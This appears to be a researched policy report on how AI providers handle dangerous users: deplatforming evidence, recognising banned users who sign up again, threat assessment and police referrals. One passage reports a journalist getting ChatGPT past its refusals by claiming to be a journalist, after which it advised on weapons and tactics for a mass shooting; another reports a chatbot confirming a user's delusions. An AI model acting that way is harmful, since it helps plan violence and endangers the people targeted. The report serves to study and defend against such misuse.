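In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 forums for hateful content but left their members' accounts open, so researchers could track the same people on the site before and after. This is rarely possible when individuals are banned. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) compared about 189,000 users who had commented in the banned forums with the rest of Reddit. The affected users wrote about 20% fewer slurs in the forums that remained. They also used fewer slurs relative to other people in the same threads, so the drop was not just because they had moved to more polite discussions. The most active of them commented 10% more than before, and the researchers found no sign that members had rebuilt the banned forums elsewhere on Reddit.

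*The Great Ban* (2024), a study of the same event, found that a minority of the 13,963 users who stayed active became much more toxic, especially former members of r/The_Donald and r/ConsumeProduct. This is compatible with Di Lizia and Shevchenko's finding, because they estimated an average effect on slurs, and average slur use can fall while a small group becomes more toxic. They also compared the affected users with others over the same months, which guards against mistaking a general change on Reddit in the summer of 2020 for an effect of the ban.

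These users kept their accounts, so Reddit's moderators could still see what they wrote and act on it. An AI provider that closes an account loses that ability. The Reddit result is better evidence for milder measures, such as ending a conversation about violence and pausing the account, than for a ban.

### What happens to the audience

Deplatforming has worked most clearly on the people who used to read the banned accounts. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) examined six occasions on which Facebook removed the core members of a hate organisation at once, several hundred people each time. Both authors worked for Meta and had daily records that outsiders cannot get. They sampled 26,359 people who had interacted with the removed members or seen several of their posts. Because the removals took place on different dates, they could compare audiences already affected with audiences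 not yet affected.

After a removal, the average audience member saw nearly 0.5 fewer pieces of hateful content per day, down from 4.9. Part of that drop came from the removed people no longer posting, but audience members also saw less hateful content from everyone else. The quarter of the audience who had viewed the organisation's posts most saw and wrote more hateful content at first, but within two months they too had fallen below their earlier level.

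Thomas and Wahedi could observe only Facebook, so they did not measure what the several hundred removed people did next, or whether their closest followers rejoined them on another site. They argued that the temporary backlash on Facebook suggests the followers had no other meeting place ready, because otherwise they would have gone there.

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter carried out a much larger removal, closing about 70,000 accounts that spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) draws on a panel of more than 500,000 active users and finds that the removals reduced the circulation of misinformation. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) notes in its summary of the research that users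 who had followed the banned accounts also tended to share less misinformation.

Buntain and Snegovaya studied 1,778 Twitter accounts belonging to people who had answered a political survey before the removals. They estimated each person's politics day by day from the news sites the person linked to, and compared the accounts with similar ones on Reddit. The Twitter users became more extreme just after the removals, then moved towards the centre over the following year. Conservatives were more likely than others to stop using Twitter, so some of the people who reacted most strongly may have left the sample. An earlier study by Buntain and others found that public interest in Gab rose after the January removals and stayed higher, and that Gab became more toxic.

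### How much of this applies to a chatbot

Bans on Facebook and Twitter made those sites better for other users by separating speakers from their audience. A chatbot user has no audience. When a provider bans a man who has been asking about his former workplace, nobody else's feed improves and he loses no followers, so the best evidence for deplatforming barely applies to him.

Moving is also easier for a banned chatbot user than for a banned group. The members of a forum have to agree on a new site and persuade one another to follow. In the process, The_Donald lost about half of its participants and the incels lost about seven-eighths. A chatbot user can start using another company's chatbot the same evening, and it works just as well without his friends.

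A banned user who moves to another chatbot still loses something if the first one was encouraging him. Di Lizia and Shevchenko's result suggests that people can become less hostile when they lose a place that encourages their hostility, even if they keep talking elsewhere. A ban might similarly help a user whose delusions a chatbot has been confirming, as Doe alleges ChatGPT did with her former boyfriend. The benefit would last only if the next chatbot did not confirm them too.

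Dating apps are a closer comparison than social networks because they ban individuals to protect particular people from physical harm. Ride-hailing companies do too, and they share a list of drivers banned for serious assaults. The dating-app tests are the best guide to what an AI provider should expect when banned users try to re-register. They show that a company can have a banned person's details on file and still let them back in, and that someone with no special skill can get past phone and email checks.

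The comparison with dating apps is limited because a ban from one can cut a user off from potential victims. Nearly all the women who accused Matthews had met him on Match Group's apps, so an effective ban would have kept him from meeting the next one there. The man with the grievance against his employer already knows where the building is and who works there, so banning him from ChatGPT protects his former colleagues only to the extent that he needed ChatGPT to harm them.

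Doe's case is closer to the dating apps, because a lasting ban would have taken away the tool her former boyfriend used to write reports about her. He could have used another model, but his urgent emails to OpenAI suggest he was strongly attached to this one. A ban probably does more good when the user depends on a particular chatbot than when he only wants information.

The journalist in the Instagram case told the Oversight Board that the man's posts had prompted his followers to abuse her and that he had stalked her in person. After the ban, he kept posting on other companies' platforms, to a much smaller audience. The smaller audience should have reduced the abuse from his followers, but it did nothing to stop him from stalking her.

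### Do bans prevent violence?

None of these studies measured whether a banned person later hurt anyone. Several of the researchers argue that online hate is linked to violence. Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite work by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, which found that online hate speech contributes to hate crimes by spreading and amplifying extreme opinions. If so, banning a popular extremist could prevent violence by his readers. But it wouldn't necessarily make the extremist himself less dangerous, and a chatbot user has no readers to influence.

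Ali and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that a ban could push someone towards violence. They suggest that the greater activity and toxicity of suspended users on Gab may be a sign of radicalisation, and they mention Robert Bowers, who posted antisemitic messages on Gab just before murdering eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018. One attacker's use of Gab does not show that a suspension sent him there or made him worse. The researchers also found that many suspended users complained on Gab about unfair treatment, which is evidence of resentment but not of violent plans.

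The effect of bans on violence is hard to measure, mainly because companies ban the people who look most dangerous. Banned users would almost certainly commit more violence than everybody else, even if the bans had prevented some of it. Comparing banned people who moved to a fringe site with those who did not would be little better, because the most committed are the most likely to move, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found. AI providers may also both ban the users who worry reviewers most and refer them to the police, so if no violence follows, either the ban or a police visit could be the reason.

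Violence is also rare, so even a fair comparison would need a very large number of users. Suppose that, without a ban, one in 10,000 users flagged for violent content would attack someone within a year, and that a ban halved that risk. A researcher would need about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No provider could ethically create the comparison group by randomly leaving some users it thought dangerous on its service.

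A provider could instead compare users who fell just short of a ban with users who were only just banned, since the two groups should be otherwise similar. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West did something like this with Facebook posts on either side of an automatic removal threshold. According to Di Lizia and Shevchenko's summary, users whose posts Facebook removed were less likely to break its rules for a time afterwards. An AI provider could count later rule-breaking in the same way, at least among people who kept an account. To count attacks, it would need police or court records on people who no longer use its service. Either way, it would learn only about borderline cases, not the users whose plans most alarmed its reviewers.

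## How can a provider recognise a banned person who signs up again?

A provider can try to recognise banned people who come back, but the record so far is poor. Match Group let banned users back in even though it had their phone numbers and photos, and OpenAI's system missed Van Rootselaar's second account. Even with the right details on file, a provider has to compare them with every new account, decide how close a match must be, and have someone check the result.

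### How account linking works

When OpenAI bans the man who asked ChatGPT about his former employer's building, it can keep his contact, payment and device details and the conversations that led to the ban. Companies often hash details such as email addresses, scrambling them so that a computer can check whether two match without anyone reading either.

When someone opens a new account, the provider can compare their email address, IP address and device with its records of banned users. It learns more if the person later subscribes with a card or mentions their old job. The provider should therefore repeat the comparison whenever the account gains a new detail, because it has the least evidence at sign-up.

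The system then turns the similarities into a score. It should weight each detail by how much more likely a match is if the two accounts belong to one person than if they belong to strangers. Suppose 60% of people who return use the same device as before, and one stranger in 100,000 appears to. A matching device is then 60,000 times more likely if one person owns both accounts. If 80% of returning people connect from the same city, and 1% of strangers do, a matching city is only 80 times more likely. A mismatch should lower the score only a little, because people buy new phones and move house.

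The provider picks a cut-off score and acts on accounts above it. A lower cut-off catches more returning people but also more strangers. Some providers may prefer to block automatically only at very high scores and send doubtful cases to a reviewer, who compares the two accounts. The reviewer may find that both mention the same employer, or that the banned man's sister is using his laptop for her coursework. The reviewer can then tell who owns the new account, but not whether the banned man is still dangerous.

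### The details a provider can compare

Almost every email address belongs to only one person, and many people keep their main address for years, so a match with a banned account is strong evidence that the same person has returned. Since anyone can have several addresses, a new address does very little to show that the person is new.

A phone number costs more to replace and usually belongs to one person at a time, but OpenAI relies on phone numbers less than it used to. People can now open an account and use ChatGPT without verifying a number (*What does phone verification look like?*). OpenAI still requires one from anybody who wants their first API key, the credential that lets other software use its models. It says it refuses landlines and internet-based numbers because they are often associated with fraud or abuse (*Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice, or other VoIP*).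 One mobile number can verify at most three accounts (*How many times can I use the same phone number*).

In *Phone only signups*, OpenAI promises to remove a phone number from its system 30 days after the user deletes the account, unless it disabled the account for a violation. It therefore seems to keep a banned user's number for longer. But phone companies give old numbers to new customers, and OpenAI accepts that someone else's earlier sign-ups can stop a number's new owner from registering. It offers the new owner only the options of contacting support or waiting for an update, which it had planned for 2025.

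A payment card usually stays the same for a few years, but couples, families and small firms often share one. A purchase through a phone's app store can create a longer-lasting link. OpenAI links an Apple or Google Play account to the ChatGPT account that first subscribed through it, and the link can remain after the subscription expires.

An IP address is weak evidence by itself. Everyone in a house, an office or a student residence may share one, and a person's address changes when they switch from home internet to mobile data. An IP address is more useful for supporting a match based on other evidence.

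A device fingerprint is a set of technical details, such as the model, operating system, browser version, screen size and language, that together may single out one device. An unusual combination can be very distinctive, but identical office laptops may look alike, and software updates change the fingerprint. Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the device. OpenAI lets people use their account on several devices, and several people may share one family computer.

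Details that each fit many people can identify one person when combined. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites two examples. Latanya Sweeney showed that postal code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population, and another team showed that four records of where a person was and when identified 95% of people in mobile phone data. A provider that estimates a user's general area from an IP address has much coarser location data than a postal code, so it should expect to single out fewer people.

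A face or an identity document is the most stable evidence, because a person can't easily replace either, but the provider needs something to compare it with. If the banned user never showed a document, a document from the new user supplies only a name. The provider could check that against the name on the banned user's payment card or one they typed in a conversation, but many people share a name. A face is useful only if the provider collected a picture before the ban and searches each new face against all the stored ones. Tinder's video selfie doesn't do this.

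OpenAI already makes some access conditional on age checks. Its *Account, login and billing* page lists a help article for people whose accounts the company deactivated because they didn't verify their age in time. Requiring everybody to verify their identity would give the provider a reliable record for future bans, but it would greatly reduce privacy and could shut out people without documents.

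### What the Wikipedia study found

Companies keep users' email addresses, payment card details and device data private, so outsiders can rarely test how well these link accounts. What people write and do in public is easier to study. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) were the first researchers to examine ban evasion with data, in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*. They chose Wikipedia because its volunteer moderators investigate people who run several accounts and publish their conclusions.

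By March 2021 the moderators had identified 19,395 groups of accounts, each run by one person or organisation. Niverthi and colleagues merged overlapping groups and put the accounts in each one in order of creation. They then paired each banned account with the one its owner opened next, which gave them 32,661 pairs. To avoid counting persistent evaders repeatedly, they kept only the first pair from each group, which left 8,551.

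Half of the new accounts appeared within five days of the ban, though some people waited more than 1,000 days. The typical new account lasted three and a half days, compared with 18 days for the old one. About a third of the new accounts lasted longer than the ones they replaced.

The two accounts in a pair resembled each other. On average, 12% of the pages edited by either account were edited by both, compared with 0.01% when the researchers paired a banned account with an unrelated account that had also misbehaved. The true pairs also had 11.8% of their distinct words in common, against 4.6% for the unrelated pairs.

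Niverthi and colleagues trained simple statistical models on such similarities and gave them four tasks.

| Task | Accounts the model had to tell apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict at the time of a ban who will come back | Future evaders and other banned users | AUC 0.78 |
| Spot a returning user after three edits | Evaders' new accounts and ordinary new accounts | AUC 0.85 |
| Spot a returning user once the new account has misbehaved | Evaders' new accounts and unrelated misbehaving accounts | AUC 0.90 |
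| Match the new account to the old one | The right banned account and about 50 other recently banned ones | Mean reciprocal rank 0.97 |

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. With an AUC of 0.85, the model would rank an evader above an ordinary newcomer 85 times out of 100.

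In the matching task, the model lists the banned accounts from most to least likely to match each new account. Each list scores 1 if the right account comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/3 if it comes third, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all the new accounts. A result of 0.97 means that the right account nearly always came first. It was among the top five in 99% of cases.

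These results are good, but an AUC of 0.85 does not mean a provider could catch 85% of returning users with few mistakes. If the scores of evaders and ordinary users both followed bell curves of the same width, a cut-off that caught 85% of the evaders would also flag about a third of the ordinary users. A cut-off that flagged only one ordinary user in 1,000 would catch about 5% of the evaders. The real scores may follow another pattern, but the AUC alone can't rule out performance this poor.

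An AI provider's task is also harder. Niverthi and colleagues gave the matching model about 50 recently banned accounts, one of which was always the correct match. A provider has to search a far longer list, and nearly every new account has no true match on it. The test data for early detection had about 57 ordinary pairs for every true one, while a provider may see 100,000 ordinary sign-ups for every dangerous person who returns.

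The data also include only evaders whom Wikipedia's moderators caught. Moderators often notice that a new account is editing the same pages as an old one, so the pairs they confirm are probably unusually similar. The people they missed may have been much harder to match. Niverthi and colleagues cite a Reddit estimate that its moderators identified only 10% of evaders.

Wikipedia evaders also tend to have a reason to resume what they were doing. Someone who wants to change what an article says about a politician has to go back to that article, in public. The man with the grievance could come back to ChatGPT for help with a job application and never mention the building again. But a provider holds email addresses, card details and device details, which Niverthi and colleagues left out so that volunteer moderators could use their method. By combining those with behaviour, a provider could recognise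 evaders better than their method did.

They advised moderators to use the models only for serious cases and never to penalise somebody on suspicion alone.

### Recognising people by what they write

*Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (Raszewski and De Kock, 2025) applies a more powerful language model to a closely related problem, identifying people who run several Wikipedia accounts at the same time rather than people who return after a ban. Earlier programs were trained on many investigations combined, so they learned how deceptive editors write in general, but an investigator wants to know whether one particular person wrote both sets of edits.

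They therefore used meta-learning, training a model on thousands of separate investigations so that it could adapt to a new author from a few examples. In each of 1,355 test investigations, the model learned from one account's edits and then had to pick out edits made by the same person's other accounts. It reached an AUC of 0.79, against 0.68 for the same model without meta-learning.

When the model tested by Raszewski and De Kock attributed an edit to a particular person, it was right 69% of the time, and it found 71% of that person's edits. It worked from the short notes that editors attach to their changes, about a quarter of which were blank. Because about a third of the edits in the data were that person's, these figures imply that the model wrongly attributed to them roughly one in six of everybody else's edits. That error rate would make the model useless for checking a million strangers.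 Raszewski and De Kock concluded that the method could prompt or support a human investigation but not replace one.

Writers who try to disguise their style are even harder to identify. Chatbot users also paste in a lot of text they did not write, such as emails, articles and assignments, and the provider can learn little about their style from it.

The content of people's writing may identify them better than its style. Lermen and colleagues, a team from the research programme MATS, ETH Zurich and Anthropic, studied this as a threat to anonymous internet users. In the experiment closest to ban evasion, they split the comments of 5,000 active Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, with a one-year gap between them. They then tried to match each user's two sets among 10,000 candidates, half of them decoys. They likened this to linking an abandoned account to a new one.

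One language model discarded comments that revealed nothing, and another condensed the rest into a list of interests, circumstances and habits. Software then found the 15 candidates with the most similar lists, and the right person was among them about 80% of the time. A language model chose the best of the 15. A smaller model then compared the proposed matches with one another and ranked them by plausibility, so that the researchers could keep only the most convincing. At a cut-off where 99% of the matches were right, the method identified a third of the users. An older method that compared which forums people had posted in identified almost nobody, even when the researchers allowed 10% of its matches to be wrong.

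A provider could do the same with conversations, which are often longer and more personal than Reddit comments. It would have all of the banned account's conversations, but none from a new account at first. In a test with film discussions, Lermen and colleagues identified 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten, with the cut-off set so that 90% of matches were right. A match may therefore come weeks after sign-up, or never if the person asks only a few questions.

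The researchers also had to drop 83 users because a language model classed their comments as inappropriate and refused to summarise them. A provider comparing accounts banned for violence may get similar refusals unless it uses a model set up for the task.

In most of the experiments, every user had a match to find. Lermen and colleagues also calculated how a simpler version of the method would perform if only one user in 10,000 had a match. They found that it could still identify 9% of those users, with 90% of its matches correct. To be that accurate, the method could wrongly match only about one in a million people who have no match. Their test included 5,000 such people, far too few to measure so low a rate. The method probably made no false matches among them at its strictest setting, since a single one would have cut the share of correct matches to about 4%.

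Ordinary people can also resemble one another. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a paper on detecting groups of accounts that work together to copy an AI model, gives the example of hundreds of students sending a chatbot the same homework problems. It proves that if an innocent group behaves exactly like the guilty one with probability π in a given week, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of α can't catch the guilty group more than α/π of the time. For example, if innocent groups look the same one week in five and the monitor may raise a false alarm in 1% of weeks, it will catch at most 5% of real cases. Individuals present a similar problem. Thousands of people ask about the same news story or video game weapon, so a shared topic is poor evidence that two accounts have one owner. Mentions of the same street or former manager are much better evidence.

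*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) points out that genuine users' behaviour changes over time, just as deceptive users' does. A banned person who has found another job or recovered from a crisis may write about quite different things. A system that relies on conversations is therefore more likely to recognise someone if they are still angry about the same employer, and that is also when the provider has most reason to care.

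### Why most matches can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false matches when the people it is meant to find are rare. As an invented example, suppose that a provider receives 1,000,000 sign-ups a day, 10 of them from dangerous people it has banned. Its detector recognises 85% of those 10 and wrongly links 0.1% of everyone else to a banned account.

The detector would then find 8.5 of the 10 on an average day, and would also produce about 1,000 false matches. Only 8.5 of roughly 1,008 alerts would be right, or 0.8%. The general formula is:

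share of alerts that are right = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of sign-ups that come from people the provider is looking for, t is the share of those sign-ups that the detector recognises, and f is the share of all other sign-ups that it wrongly links to those people. In the example, p is 0.00001, t is 0.85 and f is 0.001. Lermen and colleagues use a fuller version that also counts cases where a system detects that a person is on the list but picks the wrong entry.

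Reviewing 1,000 innocent people a day is expensive, and banning them automatically would lock out 365,000 a year to stop about 3,100 returns. The provider can reduce the false matches with a second check that uses different evidence. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the true matches (t) and 1% of the false ones (f). That leaves 7.65 true matches and 10 false ones a day, so 43% of the remaining alerts are correct.

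That improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Suppose the first links accounts that share a device and the second compares IP addresses. Both would flag the banned man's sister, who uses his laptop in the same house. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false matches for reasons like this, the provider would still get 500 false alerts a day, and only 1.5% of its alerts would be right. Comparing conversations would be a better second check, since the sister probably doesn't write about his former employer.

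A second check can also cost more per person than the first, because it covers far fewer people. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each profile when they had an AI agent search the web for the person behind it. Checking a million sign-ups a day this way would cost at least $1 million a day, while checking 1,000 alerts would cost at most $4,000. A provider could likewise ask for identity documents only from the roughly 1,000 people whom the first check flags, so almost nobody would have to show one.

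### Why a short list helps

The number of false matches also grows with the number of banned accounts the provider compares each newcomer with. Anthropic counted 11.4 million bans in half a year. If two strangers' accounts looked alike only once in a billion comparisons, checking a million sign-ups a day against a list that long would produce about 11,400 false matches a day, while checking them against only the 5,000 most dangerous users would produce five.

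The table applies this to the invented provider, assuming that the short list has a hundredth as many entries as the full one and so produces a hundredth as many false matches.

| Method | True matches a day | False matches a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list, one check | 8.5 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Full list, two independent checks | 7.65 | 10 | 43% |
| Full list, second check repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 7.65 | 500 | 1.5% |
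| Short list, one check | 8.5 | 10 | 46% |
| Short list that omits four of the ten people, one check | 5.1 | 10 | 34% |
| Short list, two independent checks | 7.65 | 0.1 | 99% |

If a provider compares new accounts with only a short list of banned people, it will have few false matches to sort out. It can then use more of its evidence by setting a lower cut-off for a match, repeating the comparison as a new account builds up activity, and having a person read every doubtful case. A short list would also spare people banned for sharing a password from intrusive methods, such as comparing conversations.

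The provider then has to decide who belongs on the list, and it will leave out some people who turn out to be dangerous. If OpenAI had listed only the users it referred to the police, it would not have checked Van Rootselaar's second account against her first. The threshold for listing someone should therefore be lower than the threshold for referral, so that the list includes people who worried reviewers but did not seem about to act.

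### What providers do now

Providers reveal little about how they link accounts. In the clearest recent example, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts can use the same device or payment card around 2 November 2026, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. People who exceed the limit see the message "Device limit reached".

ctsd's *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), a blog post by a German IT company, attributes the limits to device fingerprinting and to linking accounts through their cards. OpenAI has not published the thresholds, and its list of help articles about accounts and billing has none on either limit. The company ctsd thinks the aim is commercial, to stop people from combining several cheap subscriptions instead of buying a more expensive plan.

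If these reports are right, OpenAI can now recognise a device or a card across accounts on a large scale. The limits do little against a dangerous user who returns, because they count accounts regardless of whether OpenAI has banned one of them, and they don't apply to free accounts. But OpenAI could use the same records to look for banned users, and may already do so in the system for spotting repeat violators that O'Leary described.

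A shared detail can wrongly link different people. ctsd gives the example of an advertising agency that pays for several employees' accounts with one card. A system that treated the card as proof of identity would link them all. If OpenAI banned one employee for threatening somebody, it would have to avoid banning the rest.

Like Google, OpenAI lets people hold several accounts. According to OpenAI's *Using multiple ChatGPT accounts on web and mobile*, a second account can be free, and users can stay signed in to two at once. OpenAI therefore has to establish both that the same person owns two accounts and that it banned that person from the service, rather than closing one account for a reason that doesn't apply to the other, such as a missed age check.

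Account linking works best when a banned person returns soon, on their own devices, to continue with the same subject. It works badly when the new account has little in common with the old one, whether by design or because the person has replaced their phone and changed jobs. It can't catch someone who never opens an account in their own name, or who uses another firm's app when that firm holds the user records. A determined person is more likely to fall into these groups, so a provider should not take the lack of a match as a sign that a banned user has gone away.

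A provider that counts only the returning users it catches can't tell how many it misses. It could find out in part by having its staff repeat the dating-app reporters' test and record how many returning accounts the system notices and how long it takes. It could also count the returning users it learned about from somebody else, such as the police or a victim, which would include Van Rootselaar's second account. Figures like these would show whether OpenAI has kept O'Leary's promise of better detection.

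## What should a provider do about the person, beyond closing the account?

A provider that recognises a banned user who returns still has to decide what to do about him. If it fails to recognise him, the days around the ban may have been its only chance to act. Schools face a similar problem with students they expel, and many now use threat assessment, the professional practice of judging whether a person is moving towards violence and managing the case over time.

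### What schools have learned about removing people

The US Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center studies attacks on schools. After the Columbine shooting of 1999, it examined 37 of them with the Department of Education. Some school attackers have been isolated and others popular, and some had good grades. The center's *Enhancing School Safety Using a Threat Assessment Model* (Alathari, Drysdale and colleagues, 2018) therefore advises schools to look at what a student says and does instead of looking for a type of student.

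In their model, a team of teachers, counsellors, administrators and often a police officer asks whether the student has a grievance, has told anyone about a plan, can get a weapon and has begun to prepare. The team also looks for anything that might stop the student from acting, such as an adult the student trusts. It then draws up a plan to reduce the risk, which stays in place until the team is no longer worried.

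The plan may include expulsion, but Alathari and colleagues warned that removing a student "does not eliminate the risk to the school community". Former students have carried out several attacks, some after a school had removed them. An expelled student may also lose friends and adults who were a good influence. The guide advises staying in touch with the student so that somebody notices if things get worse.

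An AI provider can't do this in the same way, because a school knows the student's parents, while a provider may have only an email address. But the provider may be the first to learn of a plan. Before most of the school attacks in the study, other students knew something about what was coming, and most of them told no adult. When an attacker reveals a plan beforehand, threat assessors call it leakage. If someone describes a plan only to a chatbot, the provider's reviewers may be the only people who know.

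Telling the authorities once may not be enough either. In December 2017 a 21-year-old man killed two students at his former high school. Members of an online forum had worried about his threats in 2012. Federal investigators met him in March 2016, after he wrote in a chat room about wanting a cheap rifle for a mass shooting. A relative told them that he liked to make outlandish statements.

Daviess (2026), in *BTAM*, reviewed what happens after schools assess a student. In two large studies, about 10% of cases led to attempted violence. Few attempts did serious harm, and in one of the studies, seven of 234 caused a serious injury. Students attempted violence in about 30% of the cases classed as very serious and in 7% to 8% of those classed as transient, which usually means a threat made in anger or as a joke.

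The teams could therefore tell more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, but they couldn't safely ignore the cases they rated low. Transient threats are so common that they probably led to more than half of the attempts, if nearly every case fell into one of the threat classes. These figures describe schoolchildren, and many of their attempts hurt nobody, so they don't show how likely adults who talk to a chatbot about killing are to attempt it.

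### Ban the user or watch him?

Suppose OpenAI's reviewers decide that the man who asked about his former employer's building may be dangerous. They could close his account, or leave it open and watch what he writes.

The main reason to close the account is to stop helping the person. A provider can't rely on the model to refuse. Tangermann's *OpenAI Still Hasn’t Stopped ChatGPT From Helping Plan School Shootings* describes a test in which Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist, pretended to plan a mass shooting on the free version of ChatGPT. The chatbot advised him on weapons and tactics. When he asked to practise with people running around screaming, it called this "a great idea". When it hesitated, he got it to continue by saying he was a journalist. OpenAI told Follman that it had already strengthened its safeguards.

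A banned user also learns that he has crossed a line. That may frighten or embarrass some people into stopping, although nobody has measured how many.

One reason to keep watching a user is that intentions often become clearer over time. In March 2026 a Florida man began telling ChatGPT about a break-up. Over two months he moved on to threats of rape, murder and suicide, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and an officer who read his messages saw rehearsal and planning in them, not vague venting. If OpenAI had banned him over an early jealous remark, it would have had much less to report.

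A ban could also add to a grievance. A man who thinks his employer fired him unfairly may feel that the provider has treated him unfairly too. Losing a chatbot is minor compared with losing a job, but it could matter a great deal to someone who depends on it, as Doe's former boyfriend seems to have done.

But the Secret Service guide recommends that schools keep the student in touch with people who can help, and a company that secretly reads a man's chats gives him no help. Watching also protects nobody unless staff read new messages quickly and act on them. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). If the man had meant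 it, he could have attacked over the weekend.

Anthropic follows some people over time. In July it told The Wall Street Journal that it uses a "person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early, according to The American Prospect. Its security staff appear to run the process, so it may cover only threats to Anthropic itself.

A provider could instead pause the account while it decides what to do. *Behavioral Threat Assessment and Intervention in Schools*, from the American school superintendents' association (AASA), describes a similar step, in which a team briefly moves a student to a supervised setting while it finishes its assessment. OpenAI could use the pauses it announced in October to have a specialist read the user's whole history.

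| Option | What the user can still do | What the provider can see | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nothing on that account | Old conversations, and any new account it manages to link | Reviewers find signs of planning or intent |
| Pause | Nothing until reviewers decide | Old conversations | The first day or two of an unclear case |
| Restricted access | Ordinary tasks, with no help on weapons, targets or security | Old and new conversations | Reviewers find a worrying interest but no sign of intent |
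| Watched access | Everything | Old and new conversations | Briefly, if police ask for it because a ban would alert the user |

Restricted access relies on the kind of safeguards that Follman bypassed, so it suits only people whom reviewers think unlikely to attack. The provider should tell these people that their access is restricted and that staff may read their chats. Some will then write more carefully, which is a drawback, but secretly monitoring thousands of people who have done nothing would be worse.

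### When should a provider call the police?

OpenAI requires an "imminent and credible" risk for a referral but has not published definitions of those terms. In ordinary use, a threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if that could happen soon.

In her February 2026 letter, O'Leary said the company had made its criteria more flexible after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers may now refer a user to the police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The man with the grievance has a target and has asked about a gun, but he hasn't mentioned a date. Under a strict reading of the old test, reviewers could have been unable to refer him for that reason. They can now look at everything else he has written and judge whether he might act soon.

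They still have to judge the risk imminent, a requirement that is harder to defend for a provider than for a school. A school team that thinks a student is dangerous but not about to act can call his parents, arrange counselling and check on him next week. In two large studies that Daviess reviewed, law enforcement took action in only 1% and 1.8% of cases. A provider that reaches the same judgement about an adult usually has nobody else to call, so it tells no one. Van Rootselaar carried out her attack eight months after OpenAI decided not to refer her.

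Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The wording doesn't mention imminence, so it covers more cases than OpenAI's, but it permits referrals without promising them. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has not published who decides, how fast, or against what threshold.

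A provider could set its threshold by weighing the harm of a missed attack against that of a needless police visit. A referral does more good than harm when:

p × e × H > (1 − p) × c

Here p is the chance that the user will attack, e is the chance that a referral would prevent the attack, H is the harm of the attack, and c is the harm of a needless visit. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit and a referral prevents 30% of attacks, referral is worthwhile when the user has more than about a 1 in 300 chance of attacking.

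If every case were at that threshold, police would visit roughly 300 harmless people for every attacker and still stop only three attackers in ten. This calculation leaves out police time and the people who would stop confiding in anyone if they heard about the visits, which are both reasons for a higher threshold. A provider can justify a lower one by sending police better information, which raises e, or by asking for a welfare check instead of an armed response, which reduces c.

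### What have police done with referrals?

OpenAI made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, more than two a day. OpenAI says governments sent it 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year. The company now seems to contact the police about urgent cases far more often than they contact it.

Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or agency and no figure for an earlier quarter. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the looser criteria increased the number of referrals, or how many led to an arrest. OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

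The other case involved a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

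The records of the former Goldman Sachs analyst had the same gap. The FBI passed them to the local sheriff's office about six days before his arrest in May, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). He had told ChatGPT that his former girlfriend did not know about the threats. When officers checked on her, she gave them screenshots of his harassing messages, which OpenAI could not have seen. He pleaded guilty in August to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. He had claimed to own several guns, but his lawyer said he had none, according to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026). The referral helped protect a woman who was already being stalked, whether or not he would have killed her.

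Anthropic's two known referrals are harder to judge. In September a Florida woman told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. The sheriff said she described her use of AI as a kind of diary. The San Francisco user who named Amodei as his target said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September.

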